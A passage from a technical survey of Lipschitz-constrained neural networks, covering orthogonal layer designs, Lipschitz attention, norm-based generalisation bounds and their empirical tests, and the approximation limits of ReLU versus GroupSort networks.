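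The next four methods avoid this by producing orthogonal matrices. The Cayley transform and the exponential both start from a skew-symmetric matrix A, meaning Aᵀ = −A, so exp(A)ᵀexp(A) = exp(−A)exp(A) = I. In two dimensions, A has zeros on the diagonal and entries t and −t off it, and exp(A) is a rotation through the angle t. The Cayley transform also gives a rotation, but replaces the exponential's infinite series with a single matrix inversion. LOT computes the orthogonal matrix closest to θ.

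*Almost-orthogonal layers* (AOL), from Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, need neither an inversion nor a singular value. To see why the rescaling works, write $G=\theta^\top\theta$ and $d_i=D_{ii}$. Then

$$\|\theta Dx\|^2=\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}\,d_ix_i\,d_jx_j\ \le\ \sum_{i,j}|G_{ij}|\,\frac{d_i^2x_i^2+d_j^2x_j^2}{2}=\sum_i d_i^2x_i^2\sum_j|G_{ij}|=\|x\|^2.$$

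The inequality uses 2ab ≤ a² + b², the next step uses the symmetry of G, and the last uses the definition of $d_i$. If the columns of θ are orthogonal to each other, G is diagonal and the layer is exactly orthogonal. Otherwise, the layer shrinks some directions more than necessary.

CPL and SLL are residual layers, which add a correction to their input. In an ordinary residual layer x + g(x), the sum rule gives a bound of 2 even if g is 1-Lipschitz, and 20 such layers have a product bound of about a million. The *convex potential layer* (CPL), from *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), instead subtracts the gradient of a convex function, which never pushes two inputs apart. The proof uses the same inequality as LipSDP. For two inputs that differ by δ, let u = θδ be the change before the ReLU and v the change after it. The squared distance between the outputs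 is

$$\|\delta\|^2-\frac{4}{\|\theta\|^2}\,u\cdot v+\frac{4}{\|\theta\|^4}\,\|\theta^\top v\|^2 .$$

Since $u\cdot v\ge\|v\|^2$ and $\|\theta^\top v\|^2\le\|\theta\|^2\|v\|^2$, the last two terms add up to at most zero.

SLL, from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), replaces the single number ‖θ‖² with a separate AOL-style factor for each neuron. The same proof works, with the AOL inequality in place of the spectral norm. (The full version also has a learnable positive weight for each neuron.)

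### Convolutions

Image networks mostly use convolutions, which slide a small kernel of weights over the image. A convolution is a linear map, but its matrix is much larger than its kernel. For a 32 × 32 image with 64 channels (numbers stored per pixel), the matrix is 65,536 × 65,536, while a 3 × 3 kernel has 36,864 weights.

A convolution can have a Lipschitz constant above 1 even if its kernel, treated as a small matrix, has norm 1, because neighbouring patches overlap and each pixel contributes to several outputs. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (1, 1, 1)/√3 has norm 1, but it turns a constant signal of 1 into one of √3.

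Some methods work with the kernel directly. AOL computes the sums it needs by convolving the kernel with itself. BCOP orthogonalises 2k − 1 small matrices with the Björck iteration and builds an orthogonal k × k convolution from them. SOC uses the exponential series, where each power of A requires another convolution. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with 5 terms in training and 12 at inference.

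The Cayley and LOT convolutions use the Fourier transform. If the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution with c channels multiplies each frequency separately by a c × c matrix. A suitably scaled Fourier transform preserves lengths, so the convolution is 1-Lipschitz exactly when each of these matrices has a spectral norm of at most 1. The layer can therefore use any formula for dense matrices, but it has to apply the formula once per frequency. Even when symmetry halves the work, a 32 × 32 image needs about 512 matrix inversions per layer in every training step. The resulting kernel is as large as the image, so the network also has to run in Fourier space at inference.

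### Training directly on orthogonal matrices

Instead of computing an orthogonal matrix from free parameters, one can store an orthogonal matrix X and change the training step so that X stays orthogonal. An ordinary gradient step adds a multiple of the gradient ∇f, which generally destroys orthogonality. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, multiply by a small rotation instead:

$$A=\tfrac12\big(X^\top\nabla f-\nabla f^\top X\big),\qquad X_{\text{new}}=X\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{\eta}{2}A\big).$$

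The matrix A is skew-symmetric, so its exponential is orthogonal, and so is the product. For small η, the loss changes by about $-\tfrac{\eta}{2}\|A\|_F^2$, so the step reduces the loss unless A is zero. In practice, Hu and colleagues combine this step with the Adam optimiser's momentum and scaling.

The exact exponential would take a lot of computation, but with learning rates around 0.001 the exponent is so small that a few terms of the series are enough. LipNeXt stops after the second-order term if the exponent's Frobenius norm is below 0.05, where the error is at most about 0.00002, and adds one or two more terms for norms up to 1. The SOC layer can't use this shortcut because its exponent contains the whole parameter matrix, not just one update. Small errors still accumulate in LipNeXt, so the program replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix after every pass through the data.

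The update applies to matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels. LipNeXt therefore uses no learned kernels. Hu and colleagues justify this by proving that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign.

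Their proof has a gap, and the theorem fails for very small images. On a ring of four pixels, for example, the kernel (1, 1, 1, −1)/2 also preserves distances. But the theorem holds for k × k kernels if the image has at least 2k − 1 pixels on each side. A linear map that preserves lengths also preserves right angles. Two images with a single lit pixel each, in different places, are at right angles, and the convolution turns them into two shifted copies of the kernel. If the kernel had several non-zero entries, we could place the lit pixels so that the copies overlap only where the first non-zero entry of one meets the last of the other. The copies would then have a non-zero inner product and not be at right angles, so a kernel that preserves distances can have only one non-zero entry.

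A LipNeXt block thus uses plain shifts. For an image z it computes

$$\phi\big(MR^\top\,\mathrm{shift}(R(z+p))+b\big).$$

Here R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels at each pixel, p is a learned pattern that marks positions, and φ takes the absolute value of some channels. The shift moves a quarter of the channels by one pixel, one sixteenth in each of the four directions, and leaves the rest in place. φ never increases distances, and every other step preserves them. Information spreads by one pixel per block, so a deep stack can combine distant parts of the image. Accuracy fell sharply in a test without shifts. It also fell when every channel moved, perhaps because the network then lost information about position.

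### What the methods cost

Prach and colleagues compared seven designs on the same architecture and hardware. The table gives the number of passes through the CIFAR-10 training set that fit into two hours on one A100 GPU, for networks with about 25 million and 100 million parameters. (BCOP has fewer parameters at the same width.)

| Method | Passes, 25 million | Passes, 100 million | Extra work at inference |
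|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 522 | 194 | a second convolution |
| AOL | 367 | 83 | none |
| SLL | 353 | 79 | a second convolution |
| SOC | 201 | 77 | repeated convolutions |
| BCOP | 94 | 24 | none |
| Cayley | 70 | 17 | Fourier transforms |
| LOT | 11 | out of memory | Fourier transforms |

Much of the difference comes from how computation scales with the number of channels c. For CPL and SOC, it grows as c², as in an ordinary convolution. The other methods also transform their weights, which takes on the order of c³ operations, and Cayley and LOT do this for every frequency. After training, one can compute the transformed weights once and store them, so AOL and BCOP run as fast as an ordinary network.

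Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall, though it was sensitive to its starting weights and failed with numerical errors at one network size. They suggest AOL or BCOP when inference speed matters most. Even within a fixed time, the slow methods SOC and LOT were among the most accurate.

The formulas guarantee a bound only if the code implements them correctly. Prach and colleagues excluded another method, ECO, after finding that the published implementation did not produce 1-Lipschitz layers in their architecture. One of their tests, which is easy to repeat, compares the total variance of a batch of examples before and after each layer. A 1-Lipschitz layer cannot increase this variance, so an increase reveals an error.

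LipNeXt has raised the practical limit on the size of these networks. On a machine with eight H100 GPUs, a LipNeXt model with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes to make one pass through ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. BRONet, a 2025 design that builds orthogonal convolutions in Fourier space, took 10.5 minutes with 86 million parameters. LipNeXt's training step adds at most five matrix multiplications per weight matrix, and the network trains stably with 16-bit numbers, whereas BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers at higher precision.

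### Attention

None of these layers replaces attention, the part of a transformer that lets each position in a sequence draw on the others. The proof that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant comes from Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. In the simplest case, the sequence consists of N numbers $x_1,\dots,x_N$, and the output at position i is a weighted average of them:

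$$f_i=\sum_j P_{ij}x_j,\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{e^{x_ix_j}}{\sum_k e^{x_ix_k}}.$$

When $x_i=0$, all the weights are equal. A small change in $x_i$ then shifts weight towards the numbers with the same sign as the change, which moves the average more when the numbers are further apart. The derivative of $f_i$ with respect to $x_i$ at that point is $1/N$ plus the variance of the $N$ numbers, and the variance has no upper limit.

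For the sequence 0, 100, −100, the derivative is about 6,667. Changing the first number from 0 to 0.05 moves its output from 0 to about 99.

Restricting the inputs to a bounded region makes the Lipschitz constant finite. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that this restriction is mild in practice, because the set of possible inputs is finite. But according to Luo and colleagues, the known bounds on the constant also grow with sequence length.

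Kim and colleagues' replacement, *L2 attention*, computes the weights from distances instead of products. In the simple case, $P_{ij}$ is proportional to $e^{-(x_i-x_j)^2}$. A number at distance R then has a weight of order $e^{-R^2}$ and contributes about $R^2e^{-R^2}$ to the derivative, which is small for large R. In a full transformer, learned query and key matrices transform the inputs before the comparison, and L2 attention is Lipschitz only if these two matrices are equal. The Lipschitz constant then has a bound of order log N in the maximum norm and √N·log N in the Euclidean norm. The bound therefore still grows with the sequence length N, but it no longer depends on the size of the inputs.

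LipsFormer, a 2023 design, compares inputs by the cosine of the angle between them, which keeps the scores bounded. It also replaces the transformer's normalisation layers, whose slope grows without limit as the variance of their input approaches zero. Newhouse and colleagues note that LipsFormer does not constrain its weight matrices during training, and that its published code appears to omit a small constant that prevents division by zero, without which there may be no Lipschitz bound.

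Newhouse and colleagues instead modified the attention and the residual connections, and constrained every weight matrix throughout training. Their 145-million-parameter transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 10 reached 21% validation accuracy on internet text, compared with 39% for an ordinary transformer. To match the ordinary model, they had to loosen the constraints until the bound reached 10²⁶⁴.

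That number combines worst cases layer by layer, as the product bound does, and is probably a poor guide to how the model behaves. In a batch of 393,000 tokens (pieces of text), the largest value inside the constrained network was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

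## Generalisation bounds for networks with bounded layer norms

A bound on the generalisation gap that holds for all L-Lipschitz functions of d variables shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$, where n is the number of training examples. For MNIST's 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, d = 784, so halving the bound takes 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many examples. The rate is this slow because the class contains functions with an independent bump in every cell of a fine grid. Networks with bounded weights can compute only a small part of this class.

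Linear functions show how much difference a smaller class can make. The function w·x is L-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm if ‖w‖ ≤ L. If every input has length at most B, the Rademacher complexity of these functions is

$$\mathbb E\sup_{\|w\|\le L}\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i\,w\cdot x_i=\frac Ln\,\mathbb E\Big\|\sum_i\sigma_i x_i\Big\|\le\frac{LB}{\sqrt n}.$$

The best w for given signs points along the vector $\sum_i\sigma_ix_i$. The mean squared length of this vector is at most nB², because the cross terms average to zero over the random signs. This bound does not depend on the input dimension d. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, argue that a satisfactory analysis of networks should likewise not depend on network size when the norms are small enough.

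### The spectrally normalised margin bound

The best-known bound of this kind comes from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. For a ReLU network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_k$, they define the *spectral complexity*

$$R=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^k\|W_i\|\Big)\left(\sum_{i=1}^k\Big(\frac{b_i}{\|W_i\|}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

The first factor is the product bound on the Lipschitz constant. The second corrects for the number of different functions the layers can compute. It uses $b_i$, the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows of $W_i-M_i$, where $M_i$ is a reference matrix chosen before training. Setting $M_i=0$ is enough for a plain network, while the identity suits residual networks.

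With high probability, every such network and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

$$\text{test error}\ \le\ \text{share of training examples with margin below }\gamma\ +\ \text{order of }\frac{BR}{\gamma\sqrt n},$$

up to logarithmic factors and a small term for the confidence level. Here "test error" means the probability of misclassifying a new example, and a misclassified training example counts as having a margin below γ. Rescaling the scores leaves R/γ unchanged, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound without this normalisation would be invalid.

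The proof covers the network one layer at a time:

1. *Approximate one layer.* Replace its weight matrix by an average of N simple matrices, each with one non-zero entry, chosen from a finite list. The error falls like 1/√N. For inputs of typical length r, an error of ε therefore takes about $(b_ir/\varepsilon)^2$ terms. The logarithm of the number of possible averages is N times the logarithm of the list's length, so the width of the layer enters only through a logarithm.
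2. *Follow the error to the output.* Each later layer multiplies the error by at most its spectral norm.
3. *Divide the error between the layers.* If layer i contributes $e_i$ to the final error, its cover has a log-size of about $\big(B\prod_j\|W_j\|\cdot b_i/(\|W_i\|e_i)\big)^2$. The total is smallest when $e_i$ is proportional to $(b_i/\|W_i\|)^{2/3}$, which is where the unusual exponents come from.

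The resulting entropy on the sample is of order (BR/ε)², regardless of the number of inputs. Lipschitz functions of two variables have the same exponent, so chaining again gives a rate of 1/√n up to a logarithmic factor.

Bartlett and colleagues also prove that any bound for this class must include the product of spectral norms. The class contains networks that stretch distances by the full product, even if a trained network with the same norms does not. Their lower bound omits the correction term, so it leaves open how much of that term is necessary.

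### Removing the dependence on depth

When the reference matrix is zero, every $b_i$ is at least $\|W_i\|$, so the correction is at least $k^{3/2}$. Golowich and colleagues note that even if the product of norms stays constant, the bound becomes trivial at a depth of order $n^{1/3}$. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, this depth is about 39 layers, ignoring constants.

Golowich and colleagues use the Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never smaller than the spectral norm. An earlier bound contained the factor $2^k\prod_i\|W_i\|_F$. Its proof removes one layer at a time, and each removal costs a factor of 2. Golowich and colleagues first bound the average of a quantity Z by $\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda Z}$, so that the factors of 2 accumulate inside the logarithm. There they add up to only k ln 2, and a good choice of λ reduces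 this to a factor of order √k:

$$\mathrm{Rad}_n\le\frac{B\,(\sqrt{2k\ln2}+1)\,\prod_i\|W_i\|_F}{\sqrt n}.$$

The bound's dependence on depth disappears entirely if the product of Frobenius norms is at most F and the product of spectral norms is at least Γ. The ratio ‖W‖_F/‖W‖ equals 1 only for a matrix of rank one. In a very deep network these ratios multiply to at most F/Γ, so some early layer must have a ratio close to 1. Replacing that layer with a rank-one matrix changes the output little and reduces the layer's input to a single number. The rest of the network is then a Lipschitz function of one variable, and such functions form a small class. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is of order $BF\sqrt{\ln(F/\Gamma)}\,n^{-1/4}$, which does not depend on depth or width.

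Golowich and colleagues call the assumption "quite restrictive in practice". If each of the $k$ layers has a Frobenius norm of 2, F is $2^k$ and the bound again grows exponentially with depth. Spectral norms alone cannot replace the Frobenius norms, because the complexity can then grow like the square root of the width.

*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) assumes a bound on the Frobenius norm of only the first layer, and on the spectral norms of the others. The resulting guarantee requires a very large sample. Even for linear maps with several outputs, reaching an error of ε can require a number of examples exponential in the squared ratio of the norm to ε.

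More recent work has changed the correction term more than the product of layer norms. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2026) observes that most norm-based bounds still contain this product. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example in which a new bound is exponentially smaller than a spectral one, but the example does not compare either bound with a measured generalisation gap.

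### The bounds for a small network

Suppose a two-class network has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and a single output score, and the rows of each weight matrix are orthonormal. Every spectral norm is then 1, and the network is 1-Lipschitz. Suppose also that the inputs have length at most 1 and that the network classifies all 60,000 training examples correctly with a margin of at least 0.5.

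The row lengths add up to 100, 100 and 1, so

$$R=1\cdot\big(100^{2/3}+100^{2/3}+1\big)^{3/2}\approx 293.$$

With all constants and logarithms dropped, BR/(γ√n) is 293/(0.5 · 245), or about 2.4. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 2.4 guarantees nothing. If we keep the constants from the proof, the bound falls below 1 only with about 60 billion examples or more.

The Frobenius norms are 10, 10 and 1. The bound with √k, including its constants, is about 5.0 at 60,000 examples and falls below 1 at about 1.5 million examples. For deeper networks the order can reverse. For example, ten orthogonal 100 × 100 matrices have a Frobenius product of 10¹⁰ but a spectral complexity of only about 3,200.

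Counting parameters does no worse here. The network has 88,500 weights, and √(88,500/60,000) is about 1.2, again ignoring constants. So the norm-based bounds avoid the impractically slow rate for general Lipschitz functions, but they don't certify a useful error rate even for a small, exactly 1-Lipschitz network. One could still hope that the norms rank networks correctly.

### Do the norms predict the gap?

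Bartlett and colleagues ran the first tests in 2017, with encouraging results. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random ones, and the product of spectral norms closely followed the generalisation gap. The product kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed that growth. The margins alone looked similar for true and random labels, while the normalised margins were clearly smaller for random labels. The normalised margins were also larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, which fits with MNIST being the easier dataset.

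Random labels make for an extreme comparison, though. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, warned that results from such artificial changes to the data may not carry over to ordinary training. They varied seven settings instead, with three values each, which made 3⁷ = 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10. Training continued until all of them had about the same small loss. (With repetitions and a second dataset, the study trained more than 10,000 networks.)

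For each measure they computed Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the measure and the gap put all networks in the same order, and −1 if the orders are opposite. The table also gives τ for comparisons in which only depth or only width changed.

| Measure | All settings | Depth only | Width only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.908 | −0.240 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.909 | −0.171 |
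| Frobenius distance from the starting weights | −0.263 | 0.526 | −0.166 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.934 | 0.178 |
| Sharpness, scaled to weight size | 0.484 | 0.824 | 0.269 |

The path norm combines the squared weights along every path from an input to the output. Sharpness measures how small a change to the weights can noticeably raise the training error.

A τ of −0.537 means that the spectral bound put only about 23% of pairs in the right order. It did worse than chance for each of the seven settings. Judging by the depth column, one reason may be that adding layers increases the product and the correction term, while deeper networks in this study had smaller gaps. Jiang and colleagues found that most of the measure's information about the gap came from depth. These results are consistent with the theorem, since an upper bound can rise while the quantity it bounds falls, but they undermine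 using the bound to explain why one network generalises better than another.

Even the better measures were unreliable. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) found that each of 24 measures had at least one experimental setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change.

### The product and the actual constant

These studies mostly tested products and sums of weight norms, which can be very far from Lip(f). In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) tracked upper and lower bounds on Lip(f). The upper bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, and the lower bound is the largest gradient norm over the training inputs (for several outputs, the largest spectral norm of the matrix of derivatives).

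For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet, the upper and lower bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. Near the data, the lower bound seems closer to the true Lipschitz constant. In a problem with only two inputs, where a dense search was feasible, the lower bound was 136, the search found 144, and the upper bound, the product of the layer norms, was 389. On ImageNet, mixing the images with the largest gradients raised the gradient norms by less than a factor of two. Neither check rules out a steeper slope far from the data.

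The lower and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant both grew during training. In a fully connected network with 256 neurons per layer, the lower bound rose 63-fold and the upper bound 66-fold. With 65,536 neurons per layer, they rose 40-fold and 10-fold respectively. A small Lipschitz constant at the start of training therefore does not guarantee a small one at the end, even in extremely wide networks.

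Width has a less simple effect. Test error often peaks when a network is just large enough to fit its training data, then falls again as the network grows. Khromov and Singh report a similar pattern, known as *double descent*, in both Lipschitz bounds. A parameter count would not show the second decline, because it keeps rising with width.

Tests from the past two years support distinguishing a network's weight norms from the function it computes. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet-50 on pictures of clothing and changed only the optimiser or its learning rate. Test error hardly changed, but the path norm, one of the more successful measures in the 2019 study, did. Under one optimiser it started near 10⁵ and fell steadily as the sample size grew, while under another it fluctuated near 0.1. Lowering the second optimiser's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised it to between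 10⁵ and 10⁶ for small samples. Spectral measures were also unstable.

The choice of optimiser can affect which function training finds, and Zhang and Louis agree that a good measure should change when the predictions do. But they also construct pairs of training runs, for networks with normalisation layers, that compute the same function at every step while the weights of one run grow enormously. A measure that changes with this growth depends on a difference in the weights that has no effect on the function.

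Lip(f) does not have this defect, although it must still be measured relative to the margin. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) found experimentally that the average margin divided by an estimated Lipschitz constant rose with width in the same way as test accuracy, while ordinary weight norms did not. This evidence falls short of the standard set in the 2019 study, because width could have caused both trends.

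### Limiting the constant during training

A measure that predicts poorly across ordinary networks can still be worth controlling. In *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) limited the norm of each layer throughout training by projecting the weights back to the allowed set. They used the Euclidean norm and two norms that take less computation. One of these is the maximum norm, for which a layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row.

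The generalisation gap was very small with a low limit and widened as the limit rose, which is the direction the theory predicts. Used alone, the constraint performed about as well as the leading regularisation methods of the time, such as dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Combining it with those methods improved performance further.

Test error can be large even when the generalisation gap is small, because a tight limit can prevent the network from fitting the training data. Newhouse and colleagues' transformer, for example, lost much of its accuracy under a Lipschitz bound of 10. When a constraint does succeed, this does not prove that the Lipschitz constant is responsible, because adding a regulariser also changes how the optimisation proceeds, as Jiang and colleagues point out.

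### The objection to uniform bounds

All the bounds above rely on *uniform convergence*, meaning that they limit the generalisation gap for every function in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that better norms may not be enough to make this approach work.

They began with an experiment on MNIST, using networks with five layers, 1,024 neurons per layer and one example per training step. They stopped training when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. With n examples, the test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$, but the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. The spectral bounds therefore grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. With ten times as much data, the error fell by a factor of about 2.7, while the bounds grew by a factor of about 4.8 or more. The bounds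 grew more slowly with larger batches.

Their simplest theoretical example is a linear classifier. Each input has two parts. The first is 2yu, where y = ±1 is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second is Gaussian noise in D dimensions with a squared length of about 32. One pass of gradient descent from zero gives the weights

$$w_1=2nu,\qquad w_2=\sum_i y_i\,(\text{noise of example } i).$$

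On a new input, the first part contributes 4y to the score, and the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/D). When D = 1,024n, this standard deviation is 1, and the classifier errs on about 0.003% of new inputs. On a training input, $w_2$ also contains a copy of that input's noise, which adds 32y, so the score is about 36y.

If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, the scores become about 4y − 32y = −28y, and the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed sample is exactly as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform bound can exclude a small set of unlikely samples, but the set must be the same for every classifier. It therefore cannot exclude each classifier's own bad sample, and must allow for a gap of nearly 1 between training and test error. This holds even if the class contains only classifiers that training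 produces and whose test errors are all tiny.

This classifier generalises well, but its Lipschitz constant does not indicate this. The constant is the length of w, about 6√n, and the margin is about 36, so the standard margin bound for linear functions, 2LB/(γ√n), is about 1.9 for every n.

Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons that learned to separate two spheres of radii 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell as the training set grew, but when they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points.

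The paper states the limits of its argument. The argument concerns two-sided bounds, which also forbid a training error far above the test error, though the known techniques all produce such bounds or inherit their weakness. It also doesn't rule out useful uniform bounds for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that uniform convergence fails for the learned predictor in such examples. They apply it instead to a *surrogate*, a similar predictor from a class where the method works, and separately bound how much the two predictors differ in training error and in test error. For linear regression with more parameters than examples, their surrogate is the smallest-norm exact fit to the same data with the label noise removed.

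In the linear classifier above, one can set $w_2$ to zero. The remaining classifier has few effective parameters and makes no errors, and restoring $w_2$ changes its prediction on about 0.003% of new inputs. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this modified classifier and objected that a bound for it does not fully explain the original. Negrea and colleagues answer that uniform convergence need only supply part of the explanation. Bounding the remaining difference, here the 0.003%, requires directly calculating what training does with the noise, and no such calculation is available in general for deep networks.

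## What a Lipschitz bound costs in approximation power

A small gap between training and test error is of little use if both errors are large. A Lipschitz-bounded network can fit its target poorly because the target is steeper than the bound allows, because the architecture excludes some functions that satisfy the bound, or because a close fit would require a very large network. Classification is a separate case because only the order of the scores matters.

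### The error from the bound itself

Let f be a bounded target with one output. The best L-Lipschitz approximation g has a largest error of exactly

$$\min_{\mathrm{Lip}(g)\le L}\ \sup_x|f(x)-g(x)|=\frac12\,\sup_{x,y}\big(|f(x)-f(y)|-L\,\rho(x,y)\big).$$

No L-Lipschitz g can achieve a smaller error. If g is within e of f everywhere, then |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |g(x) − g(y)| + 2e ≤ Lρ(x, y) + 2e. Rearranging gives the lower bound on e.

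To find a g that attains this value, call the right-hand side E and use the cones of the McShane–Whitney formula, with one cone at every point:

$$g(x)=E+\inf_y\big(f(y)+L\,\rho(x,y)\big).$$

This g is L-Lipschitz. Taking y = x gives g(x) ≤ f(x) + E. By the definition of E, every cone has height at least f(x) − 2E at x, so g(x) ≥ f(x) − E.

Suppose f rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.1, and L = 2. The best fit is then (1 − 2 · 0.1)/2 = 0.4 too high at the bottom of the rise and 0.4 too low at the top. With L = 10 the error disappears.

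If f jumps from 0 to 1, the error is 1/2 for every L, no better than predicting 1/2 everywhere. The function √x on [0, 1] also has no finite Lipschitz constant, but its error is 1/(8L) for L ≥ 1/2, so increasing L tenfold cuts the error by a factor of ten.

The largest error can make a fit look worse than it is. If the rise of width 0.1 is in the middle of the unit interval, a line of slope 2 through its centre, with its values cut off at 0 and 1, has a largest error of 0.4 but an average error of only 0.1.

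Sometimes it helps that the function cannot follow a steep change. Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, fitted networks to samples of sin x in which one point had much more noise than the rest. The unconstrained networks bent towards that point, while the 1-Lipschitz networks effectively ignored it.

### Why ReLU layers lose slope

The formula assumes that we can choose any L-Lipschitz function. Networks whose layers all have norm at most 1 may not be able to represent every 1-Lipschitz function, and the standard example is |x|. A ReLU network can compute it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The two weight matrices each have spectral norm √2, so the product of the norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 2, although the true constant is 1. The product is also 2 in the maximum norm. Scaling the weights down until the product is 1 changes the output to |x|/2.

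Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) proved in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* that no ReLU network avoids this loss in the maximum norm. They add up the sizes of all the changes in a function's slope along a line, including the initial change from 0 and the final return to 0. A function with constant slope 1 has a total of 2. For |x|, the slope goes from 0 to −1, then to 1, then back to 0, for a total of 4.

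ReLU never increases this total. The total of a weighted sum of functions is at most the sum of their totals, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. In the maximum norm, the absolute weights in each row add up to at most 1, so the total never exceeds 2 at any depth.

This also gives the smallest possible error. If a network is within e of |x| on the interval from −1 to 1, its slope is at most −(1 − 2e) somewhere to the left of 0 and at least 1 − 2e somewhere to the right. The total is then at least 4(1 − 2e), so e is at least 1/4. The function |x|/2 + 1/4 attains this error.

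More corners make the problem worse. The 100-neuron staircase function from the discussion of loose upper bounds has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope changes add up to 100. Any ReLU network that computes it must have a maximum-norm product of at least 50.

The gradient of a ReLU network at any input is a product of weight matrices and on-off matrices. If the weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1, none of these factors can increase a vector's Euclidean length. A neuron that switches off removes its part of the gradient, and no other layer can restore the lost length. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) concluded in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that such a network is linear if its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues (2022) proved a stronger result in *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks*: at most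 one linear piece of the network can have a gradient of length 1. The function |x| has two such pieces, so these networks cannot compute it exactly.

The same effect appears in trained networks. Anil and colleagues trained ReLU networks on handwritten digits with a Lipschitz bound of 10, but the largest slope they found over the training data was closer to 8. Tighter bounds also kept more neurons switched on for most inputs. In the worst case, about 10% of the neurons were always on and so added no nonlinearity. Huster and colleagues also saw signs of underfitting. When they penalised the product bound more strongly, accuracy fell and the certified radii eventually stopped growing, on both the training and test data.

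### Sorting instead of switching off

Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with *GroupSort*, which divides the neurons of a layer into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two, GroupSort is called MaxMin and sends (a, b) to (max(a, b), min(a, b)). Sorting rearranges the values without changing them, so it preserves the gradient's norm. To compute |x|, a MaxMin network sends x to (x, −x)/√2, sorts the pair to get (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and takes the inner product with (1, −1)/√2. Both linear steps have spectral norm 1.

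Anil and colleagues measured how much slope networks can use by having them estimate the Wasserstein-1 distance between two distributions, chosen so that the true distance was 1 and the best 1-Lipschitz function was a cone. The table gives the estimates for networks with spectral norms of at most 1. FullSort sorts a whole layer at once.

| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
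|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A good result on cones does not guarantee a good result on every target. A family of 1-Lipschitz networks is *universal* if it can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded region as closely as desired. Anil and colleagues proved universality with a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result about approximating continuous functions. Their version requires two properties of the family:

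- If it contains g and h, it also contains max(g, h) and min(g, h).
- For any two points x and y and any values a and b with |a − b| ≤ ρ(x, y), it contains a function with value a at x and b at y.

The proof builds the approximation from functions that match the target f at two points. Fix x and, for each y, choose a function that agrees with f at x and y. By continuity, it stays above f − ε in a neighbourhood of y. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the region, so the maximum of the corresponding functions is above f − ε everywhere. This maximum still equals f at x, so it is below f + ε in a neighbourhood of x. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods of x also cover the region, and the minimum of the corresponding maxima is within ε of f everywhere.

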